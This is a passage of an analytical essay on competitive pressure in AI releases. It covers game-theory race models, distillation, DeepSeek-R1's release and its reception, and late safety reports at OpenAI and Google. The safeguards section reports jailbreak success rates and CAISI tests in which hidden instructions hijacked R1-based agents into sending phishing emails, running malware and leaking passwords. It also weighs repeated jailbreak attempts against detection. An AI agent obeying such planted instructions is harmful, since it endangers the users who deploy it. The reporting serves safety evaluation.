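The rule also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, although the rival is making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model the choices of *n* teams competing to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *x* − *s* wins, so a team can get ahead by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

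A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level *s* that is best for it, given what the others do. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that number is above 1.

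The formulas for all three information settings give these chances of disaster when μ is 1.5:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams reduces the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

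When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team in the model sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, shrinking the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the safety level from 0.4 to 0.1. A real developer that reasons this way would also reduce its precautions on evidence that a rival had nearly caught up. But the model ends when the first team succeeds, so it doesn't cover whether the losing teams would then keep their own precautions.

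Choi and colleagues built a model with two firms and two periods that is closer to a choice about staging. Each firm can release its AI immediately or spend the first period on private beta testing. An unsafe AI causes harm as soon as a firm releases it, and the firm then withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe AI first keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters.

Suppose each firm's model has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A safe model earns the firm 1 per period and an unsafe one costs it 1, so releasing immediately loses 0.10 on average (0.45 − 0.55). Suppose also that beta testing catches every unsafe model. The firms learn nothing extra from releasing early, and together they would do best by waiting. But a firm that releases first benefits later if both models are safe, which has a 40% chance in this example.

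If the first firm to release would keep 60% of the later market instead of 50%, going first is worth 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. That is less than the 0.10 a firm loses by releasing early, so both firms wait. If the first firm would keep 80%, going first is worth 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12, which is more than the loss. Both firms then release early and end up worse off than if they had waited.

At 65%, the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. Going first is worth 0.06, which is less than the loss of 0.10, so a firm waits if it thinks its rival will wait. But if both release, they split the market and each expects to lose only 0.05, so a firm that expects its rival to release will release too. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Even a rumour of a rival's launch could then lead a firm to end a stage early.

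The same model can produce the opposite result. If beta testing is poor and the two firms' AI models are similar, each firm has a reason to let the other release first and see what happens. Suppose a test catches only half of unsafe models, and the firms' models are as closely related as in the previous example. A clean test lowers the estimated chance that a firm's model is unsafe from 55% to 38%. That estimate then falls to 6% if the rival releases safely, or rises to 83% if the rival's model turns out to be unsafe.

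Choi and colleagues use the term "insufficient entry" for cases where firms hold back like this even though releasing would have earned them more in total. Even so, society is better off when neither firm releases early if a catastrophe would do enough damage and the two periods count equally.

A developer shouldn't rely much on watching its rival, though. The model is based on the assumptions that danger shows up quickly and that withdrawing a product ends the harm. The second assumption is false for open weights. How much the developer can learn also depends on how closely related the two companies' risks are. Both companies' models may attract the same scammers, but the rival's release won't reveal an error in the developer's own training data.

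Qi's preprint, which describes itself as preliminary and incomplete, is directly about the timing of releases. A model gets better and safer the longer a firm works on it, with diminishing returns, and whoever releases first gets the larger share of the market. In Qi's main example, quality after time *t* is 1 − exp(−*t*), the first firm gets 70% of the market, and profit is

exp(−0.1*t*) × quality × market share.

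A firm without competitors would release at time 2.40, when quality is 0.91. With two firms, the one that goes second can still wait until 2.40 and earn about 0.21 from its 30% share. The firm that goes first earns more than that at any time shortly after 0.38, so each firm wants to release just before the other until the release time falls to 0.38, when quality is only 0.32. The best release time would be 2.64 if harm to society were counted. In this example, competition brings the release forward much more than the firm's indifference to harm does.

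Qi also considers staged releases, where a firm earns revenue in proportion to how many people it reaches and learns more about safety as the release widens. Keeping the release limited costs the firm more when being first is worth more, so Qi concludes that a larger first-mover advantage leads to fewer and shorter stages. The paper only sketches the proof, but the reasoning matches the decision rule, in which a larger first-mover advantage raises *c*.

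### After the rival has gone first

In these races, the pressure to hurry comes mostly from the fear that a rival will release soon. A developer whose rival has already released can no longer be first, which may remove a reason to hurry. In Qi's example, the leader releases at 0.38, while the follower releases at 2.40, as a firm with no competitors would.

The numbers in Qi's example don't support the further claim that two equally fast firms will release at the same moment. A firm that shared the market equally at 0.38 would earn about 0.15, less than the 0.21 it could earn by waiting. Qi cites the four frontier models that came out within days of one another in November 2025 as confirmation, but that cluster needs another explanation, such as each company's fear of what the others were about to launch.

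Google also didn't behave like the patient follower in 2023. OpenAI had already released a chatbot, and Microsoft added one to its Bing search engine about six weeks before Google opened Bard to the public, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google hurried even though it was already behind. Unlike Qi's follower, which gets 30% of the market however late it arrives, Google had an existing search business to lose, and Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing on its devices.

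Competitive pressure also usually recurs. After DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring some releases forward. That December, after Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important benchmarks, he declared a "code red" and moved resources away from planned products.

OpenAI had behaved more like Qi's follower in 2019, when it kept to its schedule for GPT-2 after two graduates had published a replica. It wasn't selling GPT-2, so it lost very little by waiting a few more weeks. A rival's release seems to reduce the pressure to hurry when the reward, such as publicity or scientific credit, goes to whoever releases first. It reduces the pressure much less for a company that loses more customers every week it waits.

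A rival's open-weight model can affect a leader's release timing differently before and after it comes out. Qi argues that a leader who expects a slower rival to give away a model will release sooner, to earn money before a free alternative brings prices down. Once the free model is out, being first is worth less, which weakens the incentive to rush the next product. Qi applies this to Meta's Llama models and says closed developers released faster after Llama appeared, but this is weak evidence because much else in the industry changed at the same time.

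### How a stage can help rivals catch up

In the models above, a rival's progress is independent of the staged release, but a stage can speed it up through distillation, in which the rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Those answers are worked examples of how to solve hard problems, so the rival doesn't first have to build a model that can solve them. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products.

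Distillers can collect few of a model's outputs while only a dozen vetted partners have access, because the developer knows who is sending requests. Once a stage is open to the public, they can spread requests over many accounts and collect much more.

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, they named six firms and listed which models each had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. One of the six was Z.ai, which had published GLM-5.2 while Anthropic's Mythos 5 was offline.

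In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. An unnamed US official told the agency that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, likewise called it part of the reason for China's rapid progress, as Just Security reported.

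White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing takes intellectual property protection seriously, TechRadar reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

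The advisory is most convincing on scale, since it describes millions of exchanges with American models. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved a company's model. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the answers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), distillation could undercut US limits on selling advanced chips to China. That gives US officials a reason to emphasise it, while Chinese developers have a reason to play it down because they want credit for their own work.

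A developer planning a staged release doesn't know how much sooner distillation will let a rival catch up. Suppose the developer gives defenders its full model and plans to keep the capability from everyone else for six months, while the public uses a limited version. Without distillation, a rival would need eight months to match the full model, so defenders would get all six months. If the rival can catch up in four months by training on the limited version's answers, defenders lose two months of that head start.

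Skipping the stage wouldn't help, because full public access would give distillers more to copy, and sooner. The risk of distillation is a reason to keep early stages narrow and hide the model's detailed reasoning. However, narrow stages bring in less revenue and less feedback from ordinary users, and if distillation turns out to be a minor factor, the developer will have given these up for very little extra time.

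## DeepSeek-R1 and the reaction of markets and governments

DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of working before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 already did. DeepSeek (2025) published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Unlike OpenAI, it also invited developers to distil the model freely.

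R1 undercut the one restriction OpenAI had kept on o1, which was that it ran only on hosted servers. Hosting also let OpenAI hide o1's full reasoning from people who wanted to copy it, whereas R1 showed its reasoning to everyone. R1 did not cut short an early stage such as access for vetted partners, because OpenAI was already selling access to o1.

### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first experiment called R1-Zero. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model it had already pretrained, and trained it further on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition maths and coding tasks. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its working in the required format, but did not grade the working itself.

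Training then made the better attempts more likely. Each attempt received a score of

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

where *r* is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Suppose four attempts are correct and earn 1 point, the other twelve earn 0, and the format reward is the same for all. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts fail, they all earn the same and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs problems that are hard for the model but within its reach.

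R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer and it rechecked its steps more often, although DeepSeek had not fine-tuned it on examples of this.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-answer. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 further examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version published that September, gives results for each step. The final round raised the AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%, but it raised the score on a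 test of how well the model answers everyday requests from 62.1% to 87.6%.

Other developers could now use the same method. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports that by September researchers were trying to apply it to existing models and to subjects beyond maths and coding.

DeepSeek also distilled R1 by training six smaller open models on its worked answers. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size and family that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%. Accusations that Chinese companies distil American models rarely include this kind of evidence of how much distillation helps. But DeepSeek had unlimited access to R1 and all its reasoning, so a company that collects answers from a hosted model with hidden reasoning would probably gain less.

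### R1 beside o1

DeepSeek announced that R1 performed on par with o1. Its paper gives these scores, in per cent:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
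| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 was comparable to o1 in maths and on most of the programming tests, but somewhat weaker in science and much weaker at recalling facts. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

Two other results make it unlikely that R1 had simply memorised the tests. On AIME 2025, which took place after DeepSeek had trained R1, the model solved 11.3 of 15 problems on average and o1 solved 12.0. Four days after its release, R1 also tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, in a ranking adjusted for writing style.

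These results were good evidence that a programmer or a maths student could replace o1 with R1, but much weaker evidence about how useful R1 would be to an attacker.

R1 was also far cheaper than OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, which would cost about two cents at DeepSeek's price and 53 cents at OpenAI's. DeepSeek's price advantage over US models did not last. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that one American model performed similarly to DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average.

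The full R1 model has 671 billion parameters, so running a private copy requires a server with several expensive chips. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, wrote that R1 was small enough for a laptop, but that is true only of the smaller distilled models. Most people who wanted the full model used it through DeepSeek's app or another company's servers.

### What the training cost covered

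In January 2025 many reports said R1 cost less than $6 million to train. That number came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published the month before, which estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. The estimate left out the reinforcement learning that turned V3's base model into R1.

DeepSeek later published the cost of that step. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, these 147,000 GPU-hours cost $294,000. Adding V3's final training run brings the total to about $5.9 million.

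Neither figure includes salaries, the price of buying the chips, or earlier research, which for R1 included experiments on a smaller model with a different type of chip. The total is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the successful runs on rented hardware, but a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent learning how to do them. The cost of repeating the runs may still have worried OpenAI and other leading developers more than DeepSeek's full spending, because DeepSeek had published its method and the next company to try could skip much of the research.

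Some people suspected that DeepSeek was hiding the true cost. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said he had information that it had secretly obtained 50,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H100 chips. Epoch AI found it implausible that DeepSeek had misreported its training cost. Both could be right, because a company can own tens of thousands of chips and use only 512 of them for one training run, as DeepSeek reported doing for R1. Much of the alarm in January rested on a misleading comparison between the cost of that run and an American company's entire budget for data centres.

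### The fall of 27 January

R1 had been available for a week, and V3 for a month, when the stock market reacted. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which NBC DFW called the largest one-day loss of market value for a US company. Insurance Journal (2026) put the loss at $589 billion. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell 3%. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro, which depend on Nvidia's chips for their data-centre business, each lost at least 8.7%. Shares in electricity suppliers such as Vistra and Constellation also fell, because investors had expected data centres to buy much more power.

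Investors reasoned that if DeepSeek could match o1 with fewer and weaker chips, technology companies might cut their orders for Nvidia's best ones. But most of the information behind this was old by that Monday, since DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in December. The delay suggests that investors were reacting to the sudden attention as well as to the model.

Several people in the industry argued that same day that the investors had drawn the wrong conclusion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that people often use more of a resource once they learn to use it more efficiently. If the computing needed for an answer falls to a tenth, total demand for computing rises as long as people ask for more than ten times as many answers. Kahn added that reasoning models need a lot of computing power every time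 someone uses them, and that businesses will pay for faster chips to avoid waiting.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar argument in February. He called R1 impressive but said investors had misunderstood it, because companies would still need computing power to improve their models after initial training (Fortune, 2025). Huang and Nadella both had money at stake in this argument, but later events supported them.

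Prices recovered quickly. Nvidia regained some of its loss the next day, and Sherwood News reported that the Nasdaq 100 recovered its losses within days. On 18 February Nvidia traded above $143, higher than just before the fall, according to The Japan Times (2025). A year later, Insurance Journal reported that the shares had gained 58% since the sell-off. If that gain is measured from that Monday's closing price, the shares were about 31% above their level before the sell-off. Analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to invest roughly $475 billion in 2026. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the original response a "massive overreaction".

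The recovery shows that investors were wrong about demand for chips, but it is much weaker evidence about whether R1 hurt DeepSeek's competitors. Nvidia can sell chips to all of them, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares that could fall.

### How governments responded

On the day stocks fell, President Trump told a meeting of House Republicans that DeepSeek's release should be a "wake-up call" for American industry and that a cheaper way to build AI would be a good thing. He announced no measures against DeepSeek.

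Other governments acted against DeepSeek's products within days, mostly to protect data. Taiwan told its public agencies not to use them, and Australia banned them from government devices on 4 February. The UK warned users about risks to their data but did not ban the products, according to headlines in Insurance Journal. The journal also reported that hundreds of companies had restricted DeepSeek's AI.

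Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek on 30 January to stop processing Italian users' data. When questioned by the authority, the company had said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google, saying that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending users' data to China, and asked them to consider removing the app from their German stores.

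All of these officials cited DeepSeek, but they were worried about its hosted service, which stores data in China. A hospital that runs R1's weights on its own computers sends no data to DeepSeek. The orders therefore addressed a real privacy problem but left the weights as available as before, including to attackers.

The connection with US export controls is much less clear. The Biden administration had issued its last major rule on AI chip exports a week before R1 came out, so that rule can't have been a response. R1 did start an argument about whether the controls worked. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued that cutting off advanced chips had pushed Chinese researchers to become more efficient. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, replied that more computing power would always be an advantage, however efficient the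 methods. A company can use it to run more experiments or to have a model attempt a problem many times.

R1 is weak evidence for either side because DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first US limits. The US did not ban their export until October 2023, so R1 shows what a skilled team could do with chips it had been able to buy legally, but not how such a team would manage under the tighter rules.

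The Trump administration then tightened chip controls and later loosened them, but these decisions are linked to R1 mostly by timing. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for sales to China of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the tighter limits. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That same week a House committee published a report on DeepSeek that called for stronger controls, so the company was part of the political debate. In May the Commerce Department dropped the Biden rule, saying that it burdened American companies and damaged relations with other countries, and in July the government agreed to let H20 sales resume.

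OpenAI, by contrast, cited DeepSeek openly. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, it argued that R1 showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It compared the danger of relying on DeepSeek to that of relying on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. It also asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to want both before R1 existed, so the submission is better evidence of how a company can use a rival's release than of what the release required.

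The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, encourages open-source and open-weight models and argues that America needs leading open models based on its own values. That passage does not name DeepSeek. Competition with Chinese open models is the obvious background, but the US might have supported open models anyway, since universities and small companies had asked for them for years. An American developer that wanted to publish weights could now cite federal policy in support.

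The plan's effect on DeepSeek is easier to trace in another passage, which directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI began with DeepSeek.

### What happened when people tested R1's safeguards

DeepSeek tested its own model on 1,120 questions about subjects such as crime, discrimination and self-harm. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are instructions written to get a model to ignore its safety training. It drew these from a collection of 2,232 and attached them to the questions at random. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the percentage it found unsafe:

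| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without DeepSeek's filter | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |

The filter is a separate system on DeepSeek's servers. It compares each user's message with a list of risky keywords, and if it finds a match, it uses the V3 model to determine whether to retract the conversation. With the filter on, R1 resisted jailbreaks better than o1, although the system rejected 87.3% of the questions. People who download the weights do not get this protection unless they build something similar, as DeepSeek advises developers to do.

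The first and third rows of the table are therefore the relevant comparison for a developer judging whether R1 is comparable to o1. The American models' results reflect any filters their companies run, because users can't remove those filters. With jailbreaks, an attacker got an unsafe answer from R1's weights about seven times as often as from o1.

Guo and colleagues describe R1's own level of safety as "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. The results for plain questions support that, but in the jailbreak tests R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that fine-tuning could further weaken the model's protections.

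That fine-tuning wasn't necessary, because DeepSeek also published R1-Zero, which had learned only from rewards for correct answers and the right format, with no training to refuse harmful requests. R1-Zero was nearly as good as R1 at competition maths.

The published tests also came too late to inform R1's release. They include results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched in February 2025, and other safety scores that DeepSeek collected in April. DeepSeek may have run earlier tests privately.

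The US government's findings were similar. On 30 September 2025, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models, including the original R1 and a May update called R1-0528. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI ran downloaded copies of the weights (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so DeepSeek's filter did not affect the results.

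Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A government that wants to promote American models has a reason to publicise poor results for Chinese ones. But DeepSeek's own jailbreak figure of 85.9% for the original R1 makes the evaluation's 94% easy to believe. The two tests used different questions and attacks, so the figures don't show whether the update made R1 better or worse at resisting jailbreaks.

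CAISI also tested the models as agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they worked with. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. Unlike weak refusals, which mainly help people who want to misuse a model, this vulnerability mainly endangers the people who adopt it. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

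Neither set of jailbreak tests measured how useful R1's unsafe answers were. A model can answer a request for weapon-making instructions but get the chemistry wrong, or repeat what is already in a library book. The 94% figure measures how often R1 complied, but the harm also depends on its ability in the relevant field.

How much harm R1's release added also depends on whether an attacker would otherwise have used o1, GPT-4o or an older open model. If every jailbreak attempt on o1 had an independent 12.1% chance of success, an attacker would have about an 86% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer in 15 attempts, the same as from a single attempt on R1's weights. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI could notice the pattern and close the account. R1's release therefore made misuse easier mostly by removing the need for repeated attempts and the risk of getting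 caught.

Chinese open models were still some months behind the best closed American ones in 2026. In the spring, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, although the tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of two months. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In its tests, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models.

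## What other developers did after DeepSeek-R1

On 27 January 2025, Sam Altman called R1 "an impressive model" and promised that OpenAI would deliver much better ones. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* reported that he also wrote "we will pull up some releases". Altman was openly linking OpenAI's schedule to a rival's release, but he didn't say which releases would come sooner or how OpenAI would speed them up.

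A company can release a model sooner because its engineers work faster, because it stops waiting for a good marketing moment, or because it shortens a deployment stage. Only the last would mean that R1 had damaged staged deployment. The best evidence of that would be a plan that a developer made before R1 came out on 20 January and then abandoned. Companies rarely publish such plans, so most of the evidence is indirect.

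### The releases that followed

| Model | Date announced before R1 | Release in 2025 | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | "around the end of January" | 31 January | System card the same day |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | None | 2 February, to $200-a-month subscribers | System card on 25 February |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | None | 27 February, as a research preview | System card the same day |
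| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | None | Late March, as a preview | Six-page model card on 16 April, longer report in late June |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | None | 14 April | No system card; some test results online on 14 May |

A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what risks it found.

OpenAI had planned o3-mini well before R1. When it unveiled o3 and o3-mini in December 2024, only safety researchers could apply to use them, as Fortune (2024) reported. Altman was aiming to release o3-mini at the end of January, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users*. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, he thanked the outside testers, said that OpenAI had finalised a version and promised it in about two weeks. OpenAI released it exactly two weeks later, so the launch is weak evidence that R1 sped up deployment.

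R1 may, however, have affected how many people got o3-mini. On 23 January Altman announced that free users would have access, the first time OpenAI had offered them a reasoning model. Three days later he promised subscribers on the $20 Plus plan 100 queries a day, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, but OpenAI (2025) gave them 150 at launch. Between the promise and the launch, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in the US App Store, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to raise the limit. R1 would also have removed a stage of the release if OpenAI had originally meant to start with paying customers, but there is no sign of such a plan.

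Xataka On reported that R1 also led OpenAI to show more of o3-mini's reasoning than it had shown of o1's. This is a more convincing example of a rival's release loosening a restriction. Anyone who wanted step-by-step reasoning to train on could already get it from R1, so OpenAI gained less by hiding its own. But the restriction protected OpenAI's technology more than it protected the public.

Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports, is the strongest candidate for a shortened stage. OpenAI released it 13 days after R1. It ran on an early version of the full o3, which OpenAI had not yet released for general use. OpenAI published the system card 23 days after the launch. Miles Brundage regretted the lack of a card at launch "or even any brief discussion of red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). *We're in Deep Research*, a post that quotes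 him, calls the launch strongly against the spirit of companies' promises to governments about safety reports.

However, OpenAI kept the release of Deep Research narrow during those weeks. According to its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), it used the time for more manual and automated testing before widening access. It opened Deep Research to Plus subscribers, with a limit of 10 queries a month, on the day it published the card (Willison, 2025).

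OpenAI also wrote that it had tested the tool before the first release. In one experiment, it put malicious instructions into material that the model would read, including images. The most successful type of attack worked 18.5% of the time on a version without the new protections and 2.6% of the time on the version OpenAI launched. If this account is right, Deep Research went through a proper limited stage, but for 23 days outsiders had to trust that it had.

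OpenAI's next releases don't fit a steady decline either. It published a system card for GPT-4.5 on launch day. In February Altman dropped the plan to release o3 as a separate model and said OpenAI would build it into GPT-5 to simplify its products, according to TweakTown's *Sam Altman backpedals on release of o3, shortly after de-hyping 'superintelligence' claims*. OpenAI released o3 separately after all on 16 April, with a safety report. That was almost four months after it had unveiled the model, compared with six weeks for o3-mini. Altman had promised to bring releases forward, but the dates give no evidence that o3 was one of them.

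### Late and missing safety reports

Google claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". In 2023 it had promised the White House a safety report for every major model more powerful than the existing state of the art, and it made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published a model card two weeks after the launch. Google told them that it had tested the model before releasing it and that a card was "forthcoming".

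The card came a week later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and said the delay might mean that Google had not finished its safety tests or that it had adopted a policy of withholding results until a model was available to all users (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation, because it promises a detailed report only after the 2.5 series becomes generally available.

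A policy of releasing previews before their safety reports would be less alarming than unfinished tests, but it would still weaken staged deployment. A preview is supposed to be an early stage with limited exposure. Google's preview was open to the public with some limits on use, and the company also offered the model widely to American college students. If a developer can give a model to that many people, call it a preview and publish the safety report months later, outsiders can't judge whether it should have released the model so widely.

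In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked the company to define deployment as when the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a set timeline. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

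OpenAI didn't publish a system card for GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. When CyberScoop asked about this for *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, OpenAI pointed to a 2023 statement that limited such work to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier".

A promise worded this way covers fewer models whenever a competitor improves. Suppose a rival releases a slightly better model a week before a company releases its best one yet. The company's model is no longer beyond the frontier, so it no longer needs a report, although nobody has learned anything new about its faults. R1 could in principle have had this effect on some models. OpenAI didn't need R1 to exempt GPT-4.1 from a report, because it compared that model with its own models.

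SplxAI, a company that sells safety testing, then ran its own tests. It set up a financial adviser chatbot with 11 security rules and tried more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI had written the instructions for GPT-4o, which put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage. New instructions based on OpenAI's advice worked better, but they took four to five hours to write, and many businesses would reuse their old ones. OpenAI could have warned them about this in a system card.

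On 14 May OpenAI opened a web page with safety results for several models, including GPT-4.1, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. The page was useful to customers still deciding whether to upgrade, but it came a month after GPT-4.1 launched.

### Reports of shorter testing at OpenAI

On 10 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety tests. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that previously took months. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week for newer models, and that one of them called the change "reckless".

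The newspaper's sources also complained about what OpenAI tested, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI had committed to checking whether someone could customise its models for purposes such as making biological weapons. This requires special datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly done it only with older, weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini, for instance, mentions a fine-tuned GPT-4o that could solve one biological task but gives no such result for newer models. A former employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints (versions saved during training) and then released a later version.

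OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no standard required fine-tuning tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation probably explains part of the change. A computer can put thousands of known dangerous questions to a new model overnight. But automation is much less help to an expert looking for a danger nobody has thought of yet, who may need weeks just to learn what the model can do.

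Comparing six months with a few days may also overstate the cut in testing time. OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access to o3 in December and didn't release it until April, so some of them may have worked with early versions for much longer than a week. The dispute over checkpoints therefore matters more, because early tests are useful only if the released model behaves like the tested one. The short testing periods didn't become a permanent rule either, since METR had four weeks with GPT-5 that summer.

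### Other reasons to hurry

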